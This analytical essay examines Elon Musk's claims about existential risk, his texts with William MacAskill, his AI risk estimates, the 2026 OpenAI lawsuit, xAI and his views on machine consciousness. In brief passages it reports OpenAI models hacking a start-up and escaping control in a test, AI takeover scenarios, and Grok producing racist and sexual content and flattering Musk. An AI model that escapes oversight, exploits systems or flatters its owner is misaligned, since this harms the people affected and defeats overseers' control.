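According to The New York Times, Musk and MacAskill had met in 2015 at an effective altruism conference where Musk spoke on a panel about AI risk. They got to know each other better through Igor Kurganov, a professional poker player who briefly advised Musk on philanthropy.

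On 29 March 2022, four months before the endorsement, MacAskill texted Musk about Twitter. Musk had been buying shares in the company but had not yet disclosed this. Semafor reports from court documents that MacAskill suggested "a possible joint effort" with Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, whose philanthropic fund MacAskill advised. The texts became public because Twitter sued Musk in Delaware for trying to back out of buying the company. Exhibits in that case include a letter from Twitter's lawyers, Wachtell, Lipton, Rosen & Katz (2022), and a list from Musk's side that names Bankman-Fried among the investors Musk's bankers had approached.

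Musk asked whether Bankman-Fried had "huge amounts of money", according to Fortune (2022). MacAskill replied that $1 billion to $3 billion would be easy, and that Bankman-Fried could go up to $8 billion without outside financing. Musk then asked whether MacAskill vouched for him. MacAskill answered "Very much so!" and described Bankman-Fried as "very dedicated to making the long-term future of humanity go well".

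Bankman-Fried did not invest. Axios' *Inside Sam Bankman-Fried's flirtation with Elon Musk and Twitter* (2022) reports that he pulled out after a phone call with Musk. FTX collapsed that November, and a jury later convicted him of fraud. Musk said afterwards that Bankman-Fried had set off his "bullshit meter".

In 2024, MacAskill said he had only wanted to introduce the two men, and that Bankman-Fried had seen Twitter as a good investment that would leave him more to give away. He said he had stayed in touch with Musk because Musk had pledged to donate at least half of his wealth, which in 2022 would have come to more than $100 billion, and for a time had seemed about to act on the pledge seriously. That was a good reason to cultivate a relationship with Musk, but MacAskill did more than introduce the two men, since he also named sums and vouched for Bankman-Fried's character in his message.

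MacAskill's interest in Musk's money also makes the August thread more impressive. Musk had just recommended MacAskill's book to 108 million followers, and MacAskill responded by listing the points on which he thought Musk was wrong.

### Which danger is the greatest?

Longtermists often compare risks, because money spent on one is not available for another. Musk has also made many such comparisons. The table lists the main ones through 2022, along with two statements that something matters more than everything else.

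| Date | Setting | Musk's words | What is at risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 October 2014 | MIT | AI is "probably" the "biggest existential threat" | Humanity |
| 11 August 2017 | Twitter | AI is "vastly more risk than North Korea" | Not stated |
| November 2017 | *Rolling Stone* interview | Climate change is "the biggest threat that humanity faces this century, except for AI" | Humanity, this century |
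| 11 March 2018 | South by Southwest festival, Texas | AI is "far more dangerous than nukes" | Not stated |
| 29 August 2019 | Debate with Jack Ma, Shanghai | "the biggest problem the world will face in 20 years is population collapse" | The world, in 20 years |
| 7 July 2022 | Twitter | "A collapsing birth rate is the biggest danger civilization faces by far" | Civilization |
| 26 August 2022 | Twitter | Population collapse is "a much bigger risk to civilization than global warming" | Civilization |
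| 12 December 2022 | Twitter | "The woke mind virus is either defeated or nothing else matters" | Everything |
| After he bought Twitter in October 2022 | Twitter | "If civilization collapses before Mars becomes self-sustaining, then nothing else matters" | Consciousness |

Musk's statements about AI from 2014 to 2018 are consistent with each other. The Shanghai remark is consistent with them too, although it looks like a reversal. Musk began it by assuming that the future with AI would be benevolent, so he was naming the biggest problem that would remain if the AI problem were solved.

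In July 2022 he dropped that condition and called a collapsing birth rate the biggest danger "by far", with no exception for AI. This contradicts his earlier warnings about AI, unless he had become much less worried about it, and he did not say that he had. Distinguishing civilization from the species does not resolve the contradiction, even though AI might kill everyone while low birth rates would only weaken societies. He had told the governors in 2017 that AI threatened the existence of civilization, and anything that kills everyone ends civilization too.

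He also changed his ranking of climate change, from second only to AI in 2017 to well below population collapse in 2022, although he added in August 2022 that he still thought global warming was a major risk. A different time frame does not explain the change, because his 2017 claim was about this century, when warming is likely to do more harm than a fall in world population. In 2022 the United Nations expected the population to keep growing until the 2080s.

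Musk called UN projections "utter nonsense" in January 2022, in an exchange about birth rates that Vice covered. He proposed a simpler method: multiply last year's births by life expectancy. This gives the size at which a population would settle if births and lifespans stayed the same. Japan had about 810,000 births in 2021 and a life expectancy of about 84, so its population of 125 million would eventually shrink to just under 70 million. That is alarming, and Musk is right that people underrate the problem in such countries. But the world had about 134 million births and a life expectancy of about 71, which gives 9.5 billion people, well above the 7.9 billion alive at the time. By Musk's method, the world's population would collapse only if births kept falling.

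Even then, the decline would be slow. If every generation were a third smaller than the one before, the population would take about 22 generations, or more than 600 years, to fall from 8 billion to one million. Societies would have centuries to change course. Falling populations could do serious economic and political damage much sooner, but it is strange to rank them first among existential risks.

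The last two rows of the table are not really rankings. Musk told his biographer, Walter Isaacson, that civilization would never become multiplanetary unless people stopped the "woke mind virus", his name for a set of left-wing ideas about identity and social justice that he regards as hostile to merit and free speech. He similarly wrote that social media, "especially Twitter", was "eroding civilization", and that human consciousness would be gone if civilization fell before a Mars settlement could support itself. He had also linked birth rates to Mars in January 2022, writing that if there weren't enough people for Earth, there wouldn't be enough for Mars.

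These statements make more sense as a list of things that could stop the Mars project than as a ranking of dangers by size. Any one of these obstacles could stop the project, so Musk can say of each in turn that nothing else matters. But this reasoning doesn't help decide which to work on first. It also treats any collapse of civilization as the end of consciousness, while MacAskill thinks the survivors would probably rebuild.

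Musk's fight against "woke" ideas resembles MacAskill's second route, since both men care about which values last. But MacAskill mainly fears that any one set of values will win too completely, and he would want debate about values to continue.

### Dangers and ventures

Critics can point out that the dangers Musk names closely match his businesses. SpaceX addresses the risk of staying on one planet, Tesla addresses climate change, and OpenAI, Neuralink and later xAI were supposed to make AI safer. He also bought Twitter, which he said was eroding civilization. If these dangers are as large as he says, his companies are among the most important in the world, and so is anything that makes him richer. Marx makes a broader version of this complaint in New Statesman, writing that it is "no surprise" that some of the world's most powerful people have taken up longtermism, and that it has little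 to offer anyone else.

Musk's ventures match his fears, as we would expect if a wealthy person built companies to deal with the dangers he feared. But the match alone doesn't show whether his fears led to his ventures or his ventures led to his fears. The order of events helps answer that question.

Musk was warning about AI more than a year before he co-founded OpenAI. The order is less flattering for Twitter. He was already buying shares when he told a TED audience in April 2022 that a trusted public platform was "extremely important to the future of civilization". After he bought the company, he said it had been eroding civilization. He may have believed this all along, but there is no public record of it.

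Musk's warnings about population collapse are the best evidence that he did not choose his fears for profit, because none of his companies sells a remedy for such a collapse. When he ranked it above global warming, he also played down the danger that gives people a reason to buy a Tesla.

A narrower criticism is better supported. Most longtermists list engineered disease and nuclear war among the major risks, but Musk has no company that works mainly on either. He has usually mentioned them as reasons to settle Mars or as comparisons for the danger of AI, and much less often as problems to solve on Earth, where laboratory safety, vaccines and arms control could reduce them for far less than a city on Mars would cost.

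## Warning about AI while building it, 2023 to December 2026

In March 2023 Musk signed an open letter calling on AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months, and on governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories refused. The Future of Life Institute, which Musk had funded since 2015, published the letter. No major laboratory paused. Musk had registered his own AI company, xAI, in Nevada about two weeks before the letter came out, and announced it that July.

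A pause would have applied to xAI too, so Musk could sign the letter in good faith. But it would have set xAI back less than any of its rivals, because xAI had no large model in training and could have used the six months to catch up.

### A curious machine

Musk's idea was that xAI would make AI safer by building one that cared about understanding the universe. In April 2023 he told Tucker Carlson, then a Fox News host, that such an AI would be unlikely to wipe out people, because people are an interesting part of the universe. He explained the idea more fully to his biographer, Walter Isaacson, in a podcast released on 20 October 2026. Huxiu's *马斯克最新访谈* (2026) prints an edited Chinese translation of it.

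The first half of the theory is about truth. Musk thinks developers should never force a model to accept contradictory claims, because the conflict could drive it to extreme behavior. His example was HAL 9000, the computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*, which is ordered to take a crew to their destination and to hide the purpose of the trip from them. HAL obeys both orders by killing the crew and delivering their bodies.

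Musk also expects that a machine curious about everything would want to keep people around, because it would find a living civilization, especially one spread over several planets, more worth studying than a dead universe.

The first half is sensible, since people can correct a machine much more easily if it is honest about what it is doing. But the danger comes from the machine's goals, which can be harmful even if its beliefs and reports are accurate. It could have exact information about how much people want to live and still give their survival no weight.

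The second half mistakes interest for care. Biologists are curious about mice, and they breed, infect and dissect them. A curious superintelligence might learn more by experimenting on people than by leaving them in peace, and it might need only a few thousand of them. It might also find something else more interesting, like Nick Bostrom's imaginary machine that cares only about the decimals of pi, and want our matter and energy to study it.

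Musk told Isaacson that a superintelligence would probably treat people as people treat chimpanzees in a nature reserve, by setting a boundary and otherwise leaving them alone. But chimpanzees need reserves because people have cleared so much of their forest, and scientists who found them fascinating used them in medical experiments for decades. To be safe, a superintelligence would have to value people's lives for their own sake, and nobody knows how to guarantee that.

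### Putting a number on the danger

Musk has estimated the risk from AI several times:

- **November 2017:** *Rolling Stone* reported that he gave efforts to make AI safe a 5 to 10 percent chance of success.
- **March 2024:** At the Abundance Summit, a technology conference, he put the chance that AI would end humanity at about 10 or 20 percent.
- **March 2025, probably:** He gave Senator Ted Cruz the same 10 to 20 percent on Cruz's podcast, and said it might happen in "5 to 10 years". TMZ's *Ted Cruz Says Elon Musk Told Him A.I. Has 10% to 20%* (2026) places the conversation in January, but it seems to be an episode from March 2025.
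- **December 2026:** He gave no figure, and said only that the probability was not zero.

Musk may have become more hopeful about AI since 2017, but his estimates don't show this because they measure different things. The 2017 figure is the chance that people succeed in making AI safe, while the later figures are the chance that AI destroys humanity. An unsafe AI might do great harm without killing everyone, or might do no harm at all. If both estimates were right and a safe AI would never destroy humanity, an unsafe AI would do so about 11 to 22 percent of the time.

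Even his lower estimate is alarming. A 10 percent chance that AI kills all 8.2 billion people now alive, and a 90 percent chance that it kills nobody, means 820 million deaths on average. At 20 percent, the average is 1.64 billion. Including the 80 trillion people William MacAskill estimates are still to be born would add 8 trillion expected lost lives at 10 percent.

### Under oath

Musk sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in 2024, accusing them of betraying the nonprofit mission he had funded. He was the first witness when the trial opened in Oakland, California, in April 2026. According to Axios' *Musk casts himself as AI's good guy in testimony vs. OpenAI*, he argued that nobody seeking a profit should control AI, or it would end up "killing us all". He later acknowledged that xAI is a for-profit company.

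These positions are very hard to reconcile. When OpenAI's lawyer, William Savitt, asked Musk what he knew about the company's safety practices, he answered that OpenAI could not be safe because it sought a profit. By that reasoning, xAI cannot be safe either. Musk could have said that a careful owner can resist the pressure to put profit first, but Altman could make the same argument about OpenAI.

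Savitt suggested that Musk worried more about safety whenever someone else was in charge. He also asked whether anyone but Musk had ever said that his 2015 meeting with President Obama was about AI safety. The question was fair because Isaacson's account of the meeting also relies on Musk.

Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers tried to keep AI's risks out of her courtroom. "This is not a trial on the safety risks of artificial intelligence," she told the lawyers, according to Jamaica Gleaner's *Worries about AI's risks to humanity loom over the trial* (2026). With the jury out of the room, she also observed that Musk was building a company "in the exact same space" despite these risks. Musk still testified that he had "extreme concerns" and that AI would be smarter than any human as soon as 2027. After he brought up a "Terminator" scenario, she told him, referring to the jury, "They got it. It's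 enough," according to SFist, citing the *San Francisco Chronicle*.

On 18 May, an advisory jury of nine took less than two hours to decide unanimously that Musk had sued too late. Gonzalez Rogers agreed and dismissed the case, Michigan Public (2026) reports. Musk's lawyer reserved the right to appeal, according to Fortune's *Jury rules against Elon Musk in suit against OpenAI* (2026). The verdict was based on the filing deadline, so it did not settle whether OpenAI had betrayed its mission.

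### "Join the club"

In July, Musk sounded more resigned. "It just seems like all roads lead to acceleration of AI," he told Zanny Minton Beddoes, the editor of *The Economist*. He said people could be sad about that "or join the club, I suppose". The News International's *Musk says 'enjoy the ride' on AI, hours before control crisis* (2026) quotes these remarks and his advice to "look on the bright side". He gave the interview the day before OpenAI revealed that some of its most advanced models had hacked a start-up and escaped human control during a security test.

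Musk also proposed that competing laboratories test one another's models for a week or two before release, according to *Elon Musk on AI* (2026), a summary of the video by a user called SmokingJoe on the forum Free Republic. Musk repeated the idea to Isaacson in October. If a rival found that a model could help someone build a nuclear weapon, the model's developer would have to delay the release and fix the problem.

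Rivals would be good testers because they have the skill and the motive to find faults. They would also have a reason to exaggerate those faults, since a delay would help them. And a check just before release would come too late for dangers that appear earlier, as OpenAI's incident did. Musk himself weakened the plan in October, when he doubted that OpenAI could take part because he did not trust Altman, though in July he had said that AI leaders should talk regularly about safety despite personal grievances.

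In August, Musk spoke to the staff of Cursor, a maker of AI coding tools that SpaceX had just bought. He told them that AI would inevitably escape human control and that SpaceX's AI division therefore had to build it before other companies did, according to *Elon Musk Just Said Something About AI That's Literally Incomprehensible* (Landymore, 2026), which draws on a report by *The Information*.

### The call for a slowdown

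On 12 September Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, published an essay arguing that companies had to pace the development of AI. An hour later Musk shared it on X and wrote, "Dario is right." Altman and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind backed Amodei the same day. Berkowitz (2026), in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, says Musk had "pointedly not joined" earlier industry-wide calls for a slowdown. This overlooks the 2023 letter, which Musk signed, so his support in September was less of a reversal than it looked.

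Within days, on 15 September, TRT Haber's *Elon Musk'tan yapay zeka tehdidine esprili yanıt* reported that Musk had answered fears about AI with a joke at the All-In Summit in Los Angeles. Its Turkish version of the joke translates as "we are all going to die anyway". Musk's case for settling Mars depends on the possibility that humanity can survive even though every person dies.

On 29 September the leading laboratories signed a voluntary accord at the White House, promising to police themselves. VandeHei and Allen (2026) wrote in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* that by early December the call for a slowdown had produced "no new laws, no real enforcement".

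According to the Russian version published by Vesti (2026), Musk told Isaacson in the October interview that AI might threaten humanity's existence but that he could do nothing to stop it. He also dismissed legislation as far too slow, because a law takes years to pass while models change within weeks. In 2017 he had urged state governors to regulate early because of the same worry. Allen (2026), in *Musk tells Isaacson "AI and robots" will need to fix deficit*, reports that Musk's regret about his months in the White House was not having gone back and "focused on AI a little sooner".

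On 1 December *Tablet* magazine released a podcast in which Musk said that a superintelligence might go wrong and destroy all or nearly all of humanity. He also named natural disasters and nuclear war as threats, and hoped that people would extend consciousness beyond Earth while they still could (RIA Novosti, 2026), but he did not address the possibility that the superintelligence would follow them.

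### Is joining better than watching?

Musk defends xAI by saying that AI is coming whatever he does, so he would rather take part than watch. He told Isaacson that taking part was more meaningful and might let him steer the technology in a better direction. This argument justifies building AI only if one company's absence would change little and its presence makes AI safer.

The first is plausible today, since OpenAI, Anthropic and Google would carry on if SpaceX closed its AI division tomorrow. But Musk's history is evidence against it as a general rule. He told Isaacson that OpenAI had ended up setting off the fiercest race in the industry, and that Anthropic had then intensified it. If so, a single new laboratory can change a great deal. Musk also said he had recently supplied Anthropic with computing power it badly needed, so his company affects the race even when its models are not in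 the lead.

The two premises are also in tension, because if xAI is too small to speed up the race, it is probably too small to make the whole field much safer. A small laboratory could still help by discovering a safety method that others copied, or by setting a standard that shamed them into improving. Musk would need to show that xAI has done something like this.

Landymore asks why it would matter who builds an AI first if nobody can control it. One reasonable answer is that a company might give the machine good values before losing control of it, just as parents influence what kind of adults their children become but can't control them once they're grown. This answer helps Musk only if he knows how to instill those values, and his theory about curiosity doesn't show that he does.

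Axios notes that Grok, xAI's chatbot, has posted racist messages, made sexual images of real adults without their consent and generated explicit images of children. Landymore writes that it has also called itself an incarnation of Adolf Hitler and praised Musk to a suspicious degree. The praise is particularly awkward because xAI promised an AI devoted to the truth.

When Savitt suggested in court that Grok had learned from racist and sexist material, Musk replied that reading such things doesn't make a person racist or sexist. That is true of many people, but a language model learns by imitating its training text, so the content of that text matters much more.

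None of these failures came close to killing everyone, and other companies' chatbots have failed badly too. A company that is careless about offensive posts could still be careful about catastrophic risks. But Grok's failures involved harms that people could see and test for, and a company that misses those gives us little reason to trust it with dangers that are harder to detect. If the risk is as high as Musk says, cutting it by one percentage point would save 82 million lives on average, and raising it by one point would lose as many. The public evidence suggests that xAI is more likely to have raised the risk than lowered it.

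Musk's objection to stopping alone is that everyone else would carry on, and a joint slowdown is the natural solution. He could therefore sign the 2023 letter, build xAI when no pause came and support Amodei in 2026 without contradicting himself.

Musk's claim in October that he could do nothing fits badly with what had happened five weeks earlier, when he and the heads of three other leading laboratories endorsed a slower pace within nine hours. None of them could stop AI alone, and they had no agreement with Chinese companies. But Musk was one of the few people whose cooperation could make a joint slowdown work. His dismissal of legislation makes that slowdown harder, because a company that falls behind has a reason to cheat on a voluntary agreement. Amodei wrote in November that the only way to make every company comply was "to mandate it in law".

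### Whose consciousness?

While Musk was building AI, he also widened his description of what he wanted to preserve. In 2014 he had hoped that humanity was not just the "biological boot loader" for digital superintelligence. In April 2025 he posted that this increasingly appeared to be the case, without saying he hoped otherwise. When SpaceX announced in February 2026 that it was buying xAI, Musk wrote that their shared mission was to make "a sentient sun" to understand the universe and carry the light of consciousness to the stars, so the sentient being he described was a machine.

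He gave a reason in a November 2026 post on X, quoted in The News International's *What if silicon is conscious?* (2026): "Consciousness is either an illusion or ubiquitous on a gradient". He added that it was "difficult to argue that carbon is conscious, but silicon is not".

Musk leaves out a third possibility, that consciousness is real but arises only in systems organized in particular ways. Brains might be organized that way and today's computers might not be, even if silicon doesn't rule out consciousness. Computers can do many things that brains do without sharing the process that makes brains conscious, if there is one.

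Both options he offers also undermine his image of consciousness as a tiny candle in the dark. If consciousness is an illusion, there is no light to protect, and if it exists everywhere to some degree, the universe was never dark and human extinction would not put the light out. Musk could reply that only rich, complex consciousness is rare and worth saving. But an advanced AI might have more of that kind of consciousness than humans do, and by that standard might matter more.

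This brings him close to Larry Page, who had asked why machine consciousness should matter less, a question Musk once resisted. Yet in April 2026 he was still telling the story of their quarrel to show that he was on humanity's side. He can consistently accept that machines might be conscious and still oppose letting them replace people, the outcome that worried him in the quarrel. But he now needs a reason to put people first beyond saying that consciousness is precious.

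Liel Leibovitz, the host of the *Tablet* podcast, asked Musk on what grounds we could call human consciousness superior to a really advanced AI if we were not created in the image of God. Musk replied that there was a "good chance" that we were, according to Giatti's *Were humans created in God's image?* He then said that Tesla was making its humanoid robot, Optimus, "in our image", and concluded, "So I guess, to Optimus, we are the gods."

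The comparison undercuts his answer, because if people have special worth because their creator made them in its own image, Optimus would have some claim to the same worth. Elsewhere in the interview, according to InfoVaticana (2026), Musk said that a superintelligence would seem more or less divine and that someone would inevitably worship it.
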